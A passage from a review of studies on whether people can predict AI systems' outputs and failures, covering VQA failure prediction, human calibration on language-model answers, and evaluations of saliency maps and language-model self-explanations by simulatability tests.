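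The failure-prediction result is harder to interpret, because the researchers reported no separate baseline for each question. Suppose Vicki is right about rain 90% of the time and about the time of day 20% of the time. Always predicting success would score 55% across the two questions. A participant who had learned only that Vicki is good at rain and bad at time would score 85%, without knowing which pictures Vicki would get wrong. Some of the 0.42 gain may come from this kind of learning, which would help a user decide which questions to ask but not which answers to believe.

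Each participant also learned about only one question, so the study does not show that someone who has learned to predict Vicki's answers about rain can predict its answers about umbrellas. The researchers informally report that people's performance with one system carried over to another. They also report that, in a shorter version of failure prediction without feedback, a researcher who worked on such systems scored 80%, while a computer-vision researcher who did not work on them scored 60%. Neither finding is described in enough detail to be strong evidence.

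### Grouped examples and explanations

The researchers also tried teaching people about Vicki with groups of pictures instead of single ones. Fourteen new participants saw 4 to 16 pictures at a time, for which Vicki had given the same answer, and had to guess that answer. This made the training much easier, and they guessed right 68.7% of the time, against 49.3% for people who trained on single pictures. But when both groups were tested on single pictures, the people who had trained on groups scored lower, at 41.6% against 51.1%.

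Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that looking for what a group of pictures had in common interfered with learning to read individual ones. A simpler possibility is that people do best when they are tested on the same task they trained on. In either case, participants' success during training was a poor guide to how well they could predict Vicki afterwards.

The researchers also tested three kinds of explanation, which they showed alongside each picture in addition to the feedback:

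- a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its five likeliest answers, without the answers themselves
- "attention maps", which highlighted the parts of the picture and the words of the question that had most weight in Vicki's processing
- a map of important regions made by a different technique, Grad-CAM, which works backwards from the answer through the network

None of the explanations produced a statistically significant improvement in either task, and in some cases people did slightly worse with them. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. One participant said that Vicki could be looking at the right spot and still guess wrong.

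With two people per question, however, each condition had only 14 people per task. Even if they had all been equally able, with 50 test pictures each, the difference between two conditions would have a margin of error of roughly five percentage points either way, and real differences between people make it wider. Feedback had a large enough effect to stand out from this noise, but an explanation that improved predictions by five points could easily have gone unnoticed. The experiment therefore shows that these explanations did not help nearly as much as feedback did, but it can't rule out a smaller benefit.

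The negative result for the confidence bars is better supported. The researchers trained computer programs to predict Vicki's failures from various kinds of information. A program that used only Vicki's confidence in its top answer scored 60%, and one that used the top five scored 61.43%, barely above the baseline of 58.29%. The bars therefore seem to have contained little information about failure. A program that combined the Grad-CAM maps with the words of the question reached 73.14%, so the maps may have contained useful information, but the program learned from about 81,000 examples and the participants had 50. A program with access to Vicki's confidence in all 1,000 answers scored 81%.

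In the 2017 experiment, everyone who saw explanations also received feedback, which might have taught them all there was to learn. A follow-up, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), therefore gave some people explanations during the test without any feedback, and gave others explanations only during training. Neither arrangement made a significant difference.

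The paper reports the same figures for the original conditions, so it extends the original experiment rather than replicating it. The extended experiment had 280 participants across all conditions, or 20 for each combination of task and question, so its groups were small too.

### Telling a language model's right answers from its wrong ones

Failure prediction matters more for a language model than it did for Vicki, because people ask language models questions they can't answer themselves. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied 301 people in this position. Participants saw a question with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, which answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o, which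 answered trivia questions.

Unlike Vicki's observers, the participants saw the answer they were judging, but most lacked the expertise to check it. When they rejected the model's choice on a multiple-choice question and picked another, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases.

The researchers compared people's confidence with the model's own. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability it assigned to its chosen answer. For trivia, they showed the model its answer again, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of "true". They then calculated how often a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure, the AUC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

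| Model judged | The model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.781 | 0.592 |

When observers only say yes or no, the AUC equals their accuracy with successes and failures weighted equally, so the untrained observers' 54.24% for Vicki corresponds to an AUC of 0.54. People who could read a language model's answer and reasons did only slightly better than people who had to predict Vicki's success without seeing its answer, though the tasks differ too much for a close comparison.

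People were also too confident overall. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The sum runs over groups of answers that received similar confidence. Suppose a person gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being correct and another 40 answers a 50% chance. If 60% of the first group and 45% of the second are correct, her error is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.20. The people who judged GPT-3.5 had an error of about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic.

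Part of this overconfidence may come from the choice of questions. The researchers picked them so that the model's confidence would be spread evenly, which favours questions that are hard for it, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% of them right. People who based their expectations on ordinary use would overestimate its accuracy on such a set. The choice of questions does not explain why people were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since the model's own confidence separated them much better on the same set.

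### Why the model's confidence does not reach the user

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's confidence fell sharply when the explanation began with "I am not sure" and rose when it began with "I am sure". Long explanations also made people more confident than short ones did, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of certainty).

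The researchers then used the existing data to simulate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's real confidence. They kept only the responses in which the two agreed and did not run a separate test. Both the overconfidence and the gap in discrimination shrank. People's own answers did not become more accurate, because someone who recognises that the model is probably wrong still needs to know the right answer.

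Models may give unreliable answers when asked how sure they are, although asking them would be an easier solution. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) had models from three families estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve.

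Newer and more accurate models do not always give better confidence estimates. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, a study of medical questions, Gemini 2.5 ranked second in accuracy but only fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third in accuracy and first in calibration. The direction of the error also varies. On the trivia questions in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, the models were mostly overconfident, but a Claude Sonnet model was underconfident. A user therefore can't correct for these errors by subtracting the same amount from every model's stated confidence.

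A better signal may be available inside the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained simple classifiers that could predict whether language models would succeed at mathematics and programming problems, using only the activity inside the models just before they began to answer. The program that predicted Vicki's failures with 81% accuracy also used information that people never saw, but it used the system's final output rather than its inner activity. The 2026 study also found that what is difficult for a model differs systematically from what people judge to be difficult. Dreyfuss and Raux found that people apply their own judgments of difficulty to these models.

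### Confidence that people attribute to machines

People may also overestimate a system before it produces any text. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments in which participants watched another agent make decisions and rated how confident it seemed, from 0 to 100. In the first, the agent chose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The researchers told participants that the agent was either another person or a robot, but generated its accuracy and response times in the same way for both.

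Participants gave the robot an average rating of 54.18 and the person 45.65. The difference remained when a "computer algorithm", shown without a picture, replaced the robot (56.83 against 48.04). It was smaller for general-knowledge questions about the populations of countries (63.15 against 59.12). When the task was to name the emotion on a face, the ratings did not differ significantly overall.

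These ratings concern how sure the agent seems, not how likely it is to be right. But the two were connected in practice. In another of the experiments, people who could revise their choices after receiving advice did so more often when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people rated machines as more confident because they expected them to be more accurate at such tasks. They tested this by having participants watch two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, with feedback after each decision. The feedback then stopped, and both algorithms were right 65% of the time. Participants still rated the formerly better algorithm as more confident, by 58.88 to 55.13. The effect is small compared with the 25-point difference in accuracy that produced it, but it shows that expectations about accuracy can affect how people interpret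 identical behaviour. The algorithms were not language models and gave no explanations, so we can't use the result to work out how much of the overconfidence that Steyvers and colleagues found comes from expectations and how much from persuasive text.

The experiment also suggests that people who have learned to predict a system from examples may go on judging it by the old version's record after a developer changes it, especially if they rarely find out whether its answers were right. Chandrasekaran and colleagues expected that people's knowledge of an AI system would need updating, and proposed familiarising them with the system again at every major update.

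## Measuring whether an explanation method improves prediction

Observers predicted Vicki no better when they saw attention maps, but that experiment was small and tested one system. To find out whether an explanation method helps, a researcher has to separate its effect from everything else that helps people predict a system, such as seeing examples or knowing the right answers. *Evaluating Explainable AI* set out a protocol for doing this in 2020 and used it to compare five methods.

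### Predictions before and after explanations

In the forward test, participants first study 16 examples, each with the correct answer and the model's output but no explanation. They then predict the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. Next they study the same 16 examples with an explanation of each output, and predict the same new inputs again. They can't look at the examples while predicting. The change in their accuracy between the two rounds is the estimated effect of the explanations.

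The counterfactual test also has two rounds. In the first, participants see an input, the correct answer, the model's output and an altered version of the input, and predict the output for the altered version. In the second, they also see an explanation of the original output. For example, a model had classified the film review "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. An algorithm changed the review to "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two", and participants predicted whether the model would still classify it as positive, which it did. One of the explanations showed that "funny" and "moment" had pushed the model towards "positive", and both words were still in the altered review. Among participants who saw this explanation or one other kind, 5 of 6 answers were right, up from 3 of 6 in the first round.

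### What each control prevents

Participants make their first round of predictions before seeing any explanations, so that researchers don't credit the explanations with what people had already learned from examples. In the forward test, participants scored about 70% in this round. According to Hase and Bansal, no earlier study had compared the same examples with and without explanations. Each participant also predicts the model's outputs for the same inputs in both rounds, so a rise in accuracy can't come from easier questions.

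The second control balances the items by whether the model was right. The film-review model classified 81% of ordinary reviews correctly, so people could have scored about 81% just by judging the reviews correctly. Hase and Bansal therefore used equal numbers of correct positives, incorrect positives, correct negatives and incorrect negatives. On such a set, always giving the true answer scores 50%, and so does always saying "positive". In the counterfactual test, the alteration changed the model's output half the time, so always answering "no change" also scores 50%. The average first-round scores of 69.7% (forward) and 63.1% (counterfactual) are therefore gains of 0.39 and 0.26. However, these scores don't measure how well people would predict the model in ordinary use, where it makes far fewer mistakes.

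Participants also had to answer every item. If they could skip items, a narrow explanation would look better than it is. Suppose one explanation gives a rule that covers only 10 of 100 cases but is always right about them, while another helps people correctly predict 75 of the 100. People who answered only when they felt able to would score 100% with the first explanation, even though it doesn't help them with the other 90 cases.

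Participants in the forward test never saw explanations for the items whose outputs they had to predict. Some explanations display the model's output or its probability, so participants could otherwise have copied the answer. In the counterfactual test, the explanation stayed on the screen, but it was for the original input, whose output participants already knew.

### Five methods on film reviews and income records

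The participants were 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took part twice, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 predictions. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative. The other predicted from tabular data, a row of facts about a person such as age and occupation, whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The five methods were:

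- LIME, which approximates the model near one input with a simple weighted sum and lists the five features that matter most
- Anchor, which finds a rule under which the model almost always gives the same output
- Prototype, a separate neural network that classifies an input by its similarity to stored examples and displays the closest one
- Decision Boundary, which shows a series of small edits that would flip the output
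- Composite, which combines the other four

The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns and the last two group the same predictions in different ways.

| Method | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | 11.3 ± 8.8 | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchor | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
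| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | 9.5 ± 8.6 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

Only two of the 20 figures are statistically significant: LIME on tabular data (p = .014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = .032). If no method worked, about one of the 20 results would still be significant by chance, so neither finding is secure. The intervals are also so wide that most of the methods could have helped by ten points without the experiment detecting it.

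If the LIME result is real, a likely reason is that every row of tabular data has the same columns, so someone who learns that the model relies heavily on education can apply this to the next person. With film reviews, learning that "funny" counts in a film's favour helps only for reviews that contain the word.

An example with Anchor shows another way an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model had called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive, and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for that output. In the altered review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet", and there were two other changes. The rule no longer applied, so it didn't help participants predict the new output. The output changed to negative, and only 7 of 13 answers across all the methods were right.

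### Showing where a model looks

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) raises two objections to this protocol. Participants always made their unexplained predictions first, so they might have improved through practice. They also saw the correct answers during training, which Colin and colleagues considered useless for predicting the model and a possible source of bias. Practice probably had little effect in the forward test, since the five changes there average only 0.2 points, but it could account for part of the 6-point average change in the counterfactual test.

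Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online, assigned each to only one condition, and analysed about 240 in each of three settings. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs on seven new ones. One group saw no explanations. Six groups each saw heatmaps from a different saliency method. An eighth group saw heatmaps unrelated to the model, to check whether any heatmap would improve scores just by making people pay attention. Nobody saw heatmaps while making predictions.

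Their measure of an explanation's usefulness is a ratio:

utility = accuracy after training with explanations ÷ accuracy after training without them

In the first setting, a model that was supposed to tell huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the images were ones it got wrong. People without explanations predicted the model's answers correctly 61.6% of the time on average, while those who had trained with Grad-CAM heatmaps averaged 82.5%, a utility of 1.34. Occlusion (1.22) and SmoothGrad (1.20) also helped significantly.

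The second setting used leaves from two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. Three methods helped. Saliency, a simple method, helped most, raising the average score from 75.2% to 84.8%, a utility of 1.13. This looks much weaker than the husky result, partly because utility is a ratio and has less room to rise when people already do well without explanations. If we use the score of the group without explanations as the baseline in the gain formula, Grad-CAM achieved 0.54 of the possible improvement on the huskies and Saliency achieved 0.39 on the leaves.

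In the third setting, people had to predict when a standard image classifier would confuse kit foxes with red foxes. None of the six methods helped, and Grad-CAM, the best method for huskies, had the lowest utility (0.90).

The researchers first considered whether the fox heatmaps were less faithful to the model or too complex to read, but neither measure explained the failure. They then compared the highlighted regions of the two classes and found that explanations were less useful when those regions looked alike. A heatmap shows which regions influenced the model's output, but not which features of those regions mattered. For a husky, the location is enough, because anyone who sees the background highlighted can notice the snow. When a fox's ear is highlighted, people still have to guess whether its shape, size or colour mattered. This account is plausible, but it rests on three sets of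 images that differ in many other ways. The evidence would be stronger if researchers used the same images and added a description of what mattered in each region.

### Editing the input to change the output

A person who can't predict a model's output may still know some of what influences it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) therefore had people try to change the output as well as predict it. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with almost 90% accuracy, while people manage only about 60%. The researchers chose this task partly because people would bring few preconceptions to it. It also deals with the problem that balancing solves, since participants who tried to work out the true answer would often be wrong.

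The 173 participants guessed the model's verdict on each review. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in that verdict, without changing what the review said about the stay. For instance, they could replace "My husband and I" with "We", but could not invent a complaint about rude staff. They saw the model's confidence update as they typed. In training, most groups also saw explanations in the form of highlighted words, and every two training reviews were followed by one test review without explanations. Participants made about 7.5 edits per review, so over 30 reviews they saw the model's response to roughly 225 different texts.

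Explanations did not significantly improve prediction, even after so much practice. For BERT, the group without explanations correctly guessed 57.1% of the verdicts, and the groups with explanations guessed between 55.7% and 60.5%. For a simple model that adds up a weight for each word, a type researchers often call interpretable by nature, the figures were still only 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% with the weights shown.

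The editing task showed a difference between groups that the prediction task had not. One group saw explanations from a simple "student" model trained to imitate BERT, including a list of the 20 words that pointed most strongly to each verdict. In the test, when they no longer had the list, these participants lowered BERT's confidence by 23.6 points on average and flipped its verdict on 31.6% of the reviews, compared with 9.2 points and 12.4% for the group that saw no explanations. The estimated effect on confidence was 14.3 points (95% interval 8.7 to 19.9). LIME and integrated gradients, which both highlight words in one review at a time, had no significant effect in the test.

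Predicting the model's verdict and editing a review to lower its confidence require different kinds of knowledge. To predict the verdict, a participant has to weigh all the evidence in the review, including words whose effect on the model she has never seen. She can lower the model's confidence by knowing only a few words that matter, and the list gave her 40 that applied to any review. Arora and colleagues recommend editing tests because these tests can distinguish between explanation methods, but someone who does well in one may still have little idea what the model will do with an unedited review.

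### How accurate an explanation has to be

These experiments tested older explanation methods, which developers applied to image classifiers and small text models. More recent studies with people have tested whether better explanations produce better understanding. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an invented AI that sorted wavy lines into two classes by a rule they knew exactly. Each line had a bump (class A) or a dip (class B) somewhere along it, among random bumps and dips of about the same size. A heatmap marked the part that decided the class. For some of the 200 participants, they shifted the heatmap sideways so that it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the right region instead of 100%.

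After 20 practice items with feedback, participants predicted the AI's output on 20 more. Half of the lines were in each class, so guessing would score 50%.

| Overlap with the right region | Accuracy | Gain over baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 0.38 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 0.25 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 0.09 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 0.05 |

Reducing overlap from 100% to 70% lowered prediction accuracy by 14.6 percentage points (95% interval 7.0 to 22.2). The results were inconclusive on whether reducing it from 100% to 85% made a difference. Learning also varied widely among participants. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants correctly predicted at least 16 of the 20 items, while many of the rest scored close to chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%.

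Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could say that the AI looked for peaks or dips. Nine described a wrong pattern and two described none. These 11 may have had the right idea but struggled to put it into words, or they may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the rule, as the shop assistant did when predicting the chatbot's prices.

Colin and colleagues had found that more faithful methods were no more useful to people. The two results are compatible, because Colin and colleagues compared methods that also differed in appearance and complexity, which may have hidden the effect of faithfulness. Baer and colleagues varied only the heatmap's position. Their experiment had no group without explanations, though, so it can't show whether a badly placed heatmap is worse than none.

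### Feeling helped and being helped

Asking people whether an explanation helped would be much easier than testing them. Hase and Bansal checked whether this would work by having participants rate, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and Composite had the highest average ratings on both kinds of data. On tabular data, LIME was rated 5.4 and improved accuracy the most, but Composite was rated 5.1 and improved accuracy by only 0.3 points.

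The researchers then looked at individual answers in the counterfactual test. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. For the income records, the range was −2.6 to +5.3. These ranges are consistent with a modest link between ratings and correct predictions, but they don't justify using ratings in place of a test.

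Baer and colleagues' results suggest that ratings carry some information when the explanations are accurate. Among participants with perfect heatmaps, five ratings of the explanations correlated weakly to moderately with prediction accuracy (0.28 to 0.43). In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. Participants with the worst heatmaps predicted barely better than chance, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% of those with perfect heatmaps. This makes ratings hard to rely on, because users of a real system usually can't tell how accurate its explanations are.

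Researchers still use such ratings. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), explanations written by a language model to accompany visualisations of an AI system raised people's perceived understanding by 0.35 points on average (95% interval 0.22 to 0.48) and their perceived trust by 0.26, though perceived understanding fell for about a quarter of the participants. Because ratings track prediction only loosely, we can't infer from the average rise that people understood the AI system better. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), a study of systems that recommend things to groups, has a more informative design. Participants answered six questions that tested their understanding, and they rated statements such as "I can predict how the model will behave" before and after the questions. Researchers can then compare the ratings with the scores and see whether the test itself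 changed people's confidence.

### Explanations that give away the answer

The main objection to prediction tests is that an explanation can score well by revealing the model's output. Colin and colleagues imagine a method whose "explanation" is just the model's output in coded form. Observers who saw it during a test would score 100% but learn nothing about how the model works. Ordinary explanations can also reveal the output. If the shop's chatbot explains a decision with "this request does not meet our conditions", anyone can predict that it refused the refund without knowing what the conditions are.

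This objection applies to Doshi-Velez and Kim's original version of forward simulation, which shows the observer an explanation of the same item she has to predict. It also applies to a more recent experiment in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025). Participants classified texts themselves, then saw how much each concept in a text had contributed to the model's choice between classes, and predicted the model's output. Their predictions could have improved just because they saw which class the contributions favoured. The items also weren't balanced between correct and incorrect outputs, since the models classified 80% to 90% of the texts correctly.

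The usual remedy is to remove the explanation before the test, but this makes the test harder for reasons that have little to do with understanding. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants found it difficult to remember what they had learned. To reduce this problem, Colin and colleagues let people refer back to training examples, and Arora and colleagues alternated training and test items. Removing explanations also disadvantages methods that people are meant to consult case by case. Integrated gradients helped Arora and colleagues' participants lower BERT's confidence by an extra 6.7 points while the highlights were visible, but only by a non-significant 1.0 point after they were removed.

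Researchers can sometimes keep the explanation visible without giving the answer away. Baer and colleagues placed the bumps and dips at random, so participants couldn't infer the class from the heatmap's position and had to examine the line itself. Researchers can also ask about something the explanation doesn't contain. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, showed 50 people a model's answers to questions that require two facts, such as "Who is the mother of this company's founder?" Participants judged whether each answer was correct, and exactly half were. Their accuracy was 58.2% when they saw only the question and answer, and 63.5% when they also saw the model's answers to the two simpler questions, who the founder is and who that person's mother is.

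The screen did not show whether the answer was right, so ordinary leakage did not cause this improvement. But simpler questions are easier to check, and a participant who knew who the founder's mother was could have used that knowledge without learning anything about the model. The experiment therefore shows that the extra answers help people catch mistakes, which is useful, but it does not show that people could predict mistakes on other questions.

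Some leakage is unavoidable, because a complete reason for an output implies the output. If the chatbot explains that it refuses all refunds after 30 days and that this request came on day 40, the observer can work out that it refused, but she has also learned a rule she can apply to the next request. A test on new requests would distinguish this explanation from the vague one about conditions.

A person who has seen an AI's explanations may learn what the explanations imply instead of how the system behaves. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tested people with and without explanations in view, and scored their counterfactual answers against both the AI's real output and what the explanation implied. For one reasoning strategy, 21% to 33% of answers matched the AI, while 31% to 43% matched the explanation.

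Researchers now run before-and-after tests on language models' explanations of their own behaviour, with people or other language models as observers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both, and *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model observer can make its predictions without using the explanation at all.

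## Predicting a language model from explanations, with people or models as observers

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heatmap or a list of weighted words. But even a clear and sensible explanation can mislead the reader about what the model will do next. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed a test to measure how often this happens, in which an observer reads a model's explanation of one answer and uses it to predict the model's answers to related questions.

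### Inferring answers from an explanation

In the paper's main example, GPT-4 answered "yes" when asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a sandwich with bacon, in Casablanca. It explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that bacon is pork. Anyone who reads this will expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it led readers to a wrong prediction.

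In this test, the target model first answers a question and explains its answer. A language model then reads the explanation and writes related questions, ten for each explanation in the main experiment. An observer works out what the explanation implies about the target's answer to each new question. The researchers then ask the target the new questions and compare its answers with the observer's predictions. This is a form of counterfactual simulation. Because the questions are new, the explanation doesn't simply give the answers away.

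Observers can disagree about what an explanation implies. Suppose a model explains that monkeys don't outlive humans because monkeys live for about 20 years and humans for about 80. Some people in the study thought they could infer from this how the model would answer "Can turtles outlive sharks?", since the model evidently compares lifespans. Others thought they couldn't, since the explanation doesn't mention turtles or sharks. Chen and colleagues therefore asked observers the narrower question of whether the explanation logically entails an answer. Questions whose answers aren't entailed count as unsimulatable and are left out of the score.

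Observers could use common knowledge to fill gaps in the model's explanations. From "omnivores can use chopsticks", for example, they could infer that the model will answer "yes" when asked whether pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. The test therefore involves some projection, since observers assume the model shares their knowledge. If the model doesn't class pigs as omnivores, it can answer "no" without contradicting its explanation, but the prediction still counts as wrong. The researchers accepted this because checking the model's background knowledge for every new question would take too long.

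### Precision and generality

The test produces two scores. Precision is the share of simulatable questions on which the observer predicts the model's answer:

precision = (1 ÷ |C\*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

Here C\* is the set of simulatable questions and |C\*| is how many there are. For each question x′, h(x′) is the observer's prediction and o(x′) is the model's answer. The bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

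Generality measures how varied those questions are:

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs of questions in C\*

The term α measures how similar two questions are, from 0 to 1. One of the study's three measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words the questions share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either, not counting common words such as "can".

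For example, suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. The new questions are "Can sparrows fly?", "Can penguins fly?", "Can ostriches fly?" and "Can bats fly?" Bats aren't birds, so the observer can't infer an answer about them from the explanation, and the fourth question is excluded. The observer predicts "yes" to the other three. If the model answers "yes" only for sparrows, precision is 1/3. Each pair of questions shares one word ("fly") out of three, so the average similarity is 1/3 and generality is 2/3.

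This measure of generality is rather crude. If we reword the third question as "Can ostriches cross rivers by air?", it shares no words with the other two. The average similarity falls to 1/9 and generality rises to 8/9, even though the explanation covers the same birds.

Interpreting precision also requires accounting for the discarded questions. In the main experiment, about 59% of the new questions were simulatable. If each question has two possible answers, an observer who predicts 80% of the simulatable ones correctly and guesses on the rest will be right about 68% of the time overall.

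### Results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, on answering yes/no questions that require several facts (StrategyQA) and on choosing the better of two replies to a post. The models explained themselves either before answering, by writing out their reasoning (a chain of thought), or afterwards (a post-hoc explanation). People recruited online made the predictions for the yes/no questions. GPT-4 made them for the reply task, because people agreed with one another so little on it.

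| Precision | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Choosing a reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

The table shows that a chain of thought is not consistently a better guide than an explanation written after the answer, even though the model can draw on its chain of thought when answering. The researchers take this as a possible sign that the written reasoning doesn't match the process that produces the answer.

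To check that bad explanations would score lower, they also made the model justify the wrong answer to questions it had answered correctly. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so observers who relied on these explanations did worse than if they had guessed.

The most important result is that an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.012). Other participants rated plausibility, meaning how factually correct and coherent each explanation seemed. Unreliable ratings can't account for the result, because different people's ratings of the same explanation correlated at 0.388. Developers often train models on human approval, and the result suggests that such training could make explanations more convincing without making the model easier to predict.

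The precision scores are harder to interpret, because no observer made predictions without an explanation. The models answered 75.9% of the original yes/no questions correctly. If they did about as well on the new ones, an observer who ignored the explanations and gave the true answer would have predicted about 76% of the models' answers, roughly four points below the average precision of 79.8%. The explanations may have added much more than four points, since some observers wouldn't have known the true answers, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

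### Predictions with and without the explanation

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (January 2026) supplies the missing comparison between predictions made with and without the model's explanation. Observers first saw a StrategyQA question, the model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted the model's answer to the follow-up. In a second phase, they also saw the model's explanation. The instructions told them to guess what the "robot" would say, even if they thought that answer was wrong.

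The study also varied how the follow-up questions were made. Three language models wrote one set each. The other four sets came from fixed kinds of alteration:

- reversing a condition, as in asking whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if somebody reshaped them to the right size and weight
- replacing a key term, such as "car" with "sports car"
- changing the strength of a word, such as "all" to "some"
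- adding one or two relevant facts to the question

The human observers were 28 volunteer university students, most of whom often used language models. They predicted GPT-4's answers to 100 questions of each type.

| Follow-up questions | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
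| Condition reversed | 36% | 40% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Strength changed | 82% | 84% |
| Facts added | 76% | 82% |
| All questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The paper concludes that explanations help people predict the model, but its evidence from human observers is too weak to support this. Their accuracy rose by two points on 700 questions, which could easily be chance. The explanations also always came second, so practice could have produced the rise. People's average confidence in their predictions rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, even though their accuracy improved slightly at most.

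On the three sets that language models wrote, people scored about 53% both with and without explanations, barely better than guessing. Chen and colleagues' observers did far better on the same kind of question, probably in part because they could skip questions the explanation didn't cover.

The volunteers' written reasons suggest why explanations helped on some questions and not on others. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up, but helped little when the follow-up changed a condition they hadn't mentioned. One participant, given an explanation that held only "if all conditions align", wasn't sure whether the robot would give the same answer after a condition changed. Sometimes a convincing detail turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. For instance, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant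 took this to mean that the model would call police work dangerous.

### The same test with language models as observers

The study repeated the test with two LLM simulators, which it calls judges. Explanations raised the accuracy of the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, by about 31 percentage points on average and that of the stronger judge, GPT-4.1, by about 15, compared with two points for people.

Part of this difference comes from the scoring. People had to choose "yes" or "no" every time, but the judges could decline to guess, and the study counted declining as a wrong answer. Explanations made the judges decline less often. In one condition, GPT-4.1 answered 76.8% of the questions without explanations and 91.9% with them. Its overall accuracy rose from 66.0% to 80.9%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 86.0% to 88.1%.

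To make the comparison with people fairer, we can assume that the judge would have guessed half of the declined questions correctly. Its accuracy in this condition would then have risen from about 78% to 85%, a gain of 7 points instead of 15. The same correction across all seven question types, with GPT-4's chains of thought as the explanations, reduces GPT-4.1's average gain from about 16 points to 7, which is still more than three times the gain for people. The published figures for post-hoc explanations are less reliable. In one condition, GPT-4.1 is reported to answer 53% of all the questions but get 56% of them right, which is impossible.

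Explanations also made the judges less likely to repeat the model's original answer as their prediction. The effect was largest when that answer was wrong. On follow-ups written by GPT-4, the stronger judge repeated GPT-4's wrong answers about 30 percentage points less often when given post-hoc explanations. The reduction was much smaller on most of the fixed alterations, which is another reason to compare results across several kinds of question.

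### Explanations of summaries and medical advice

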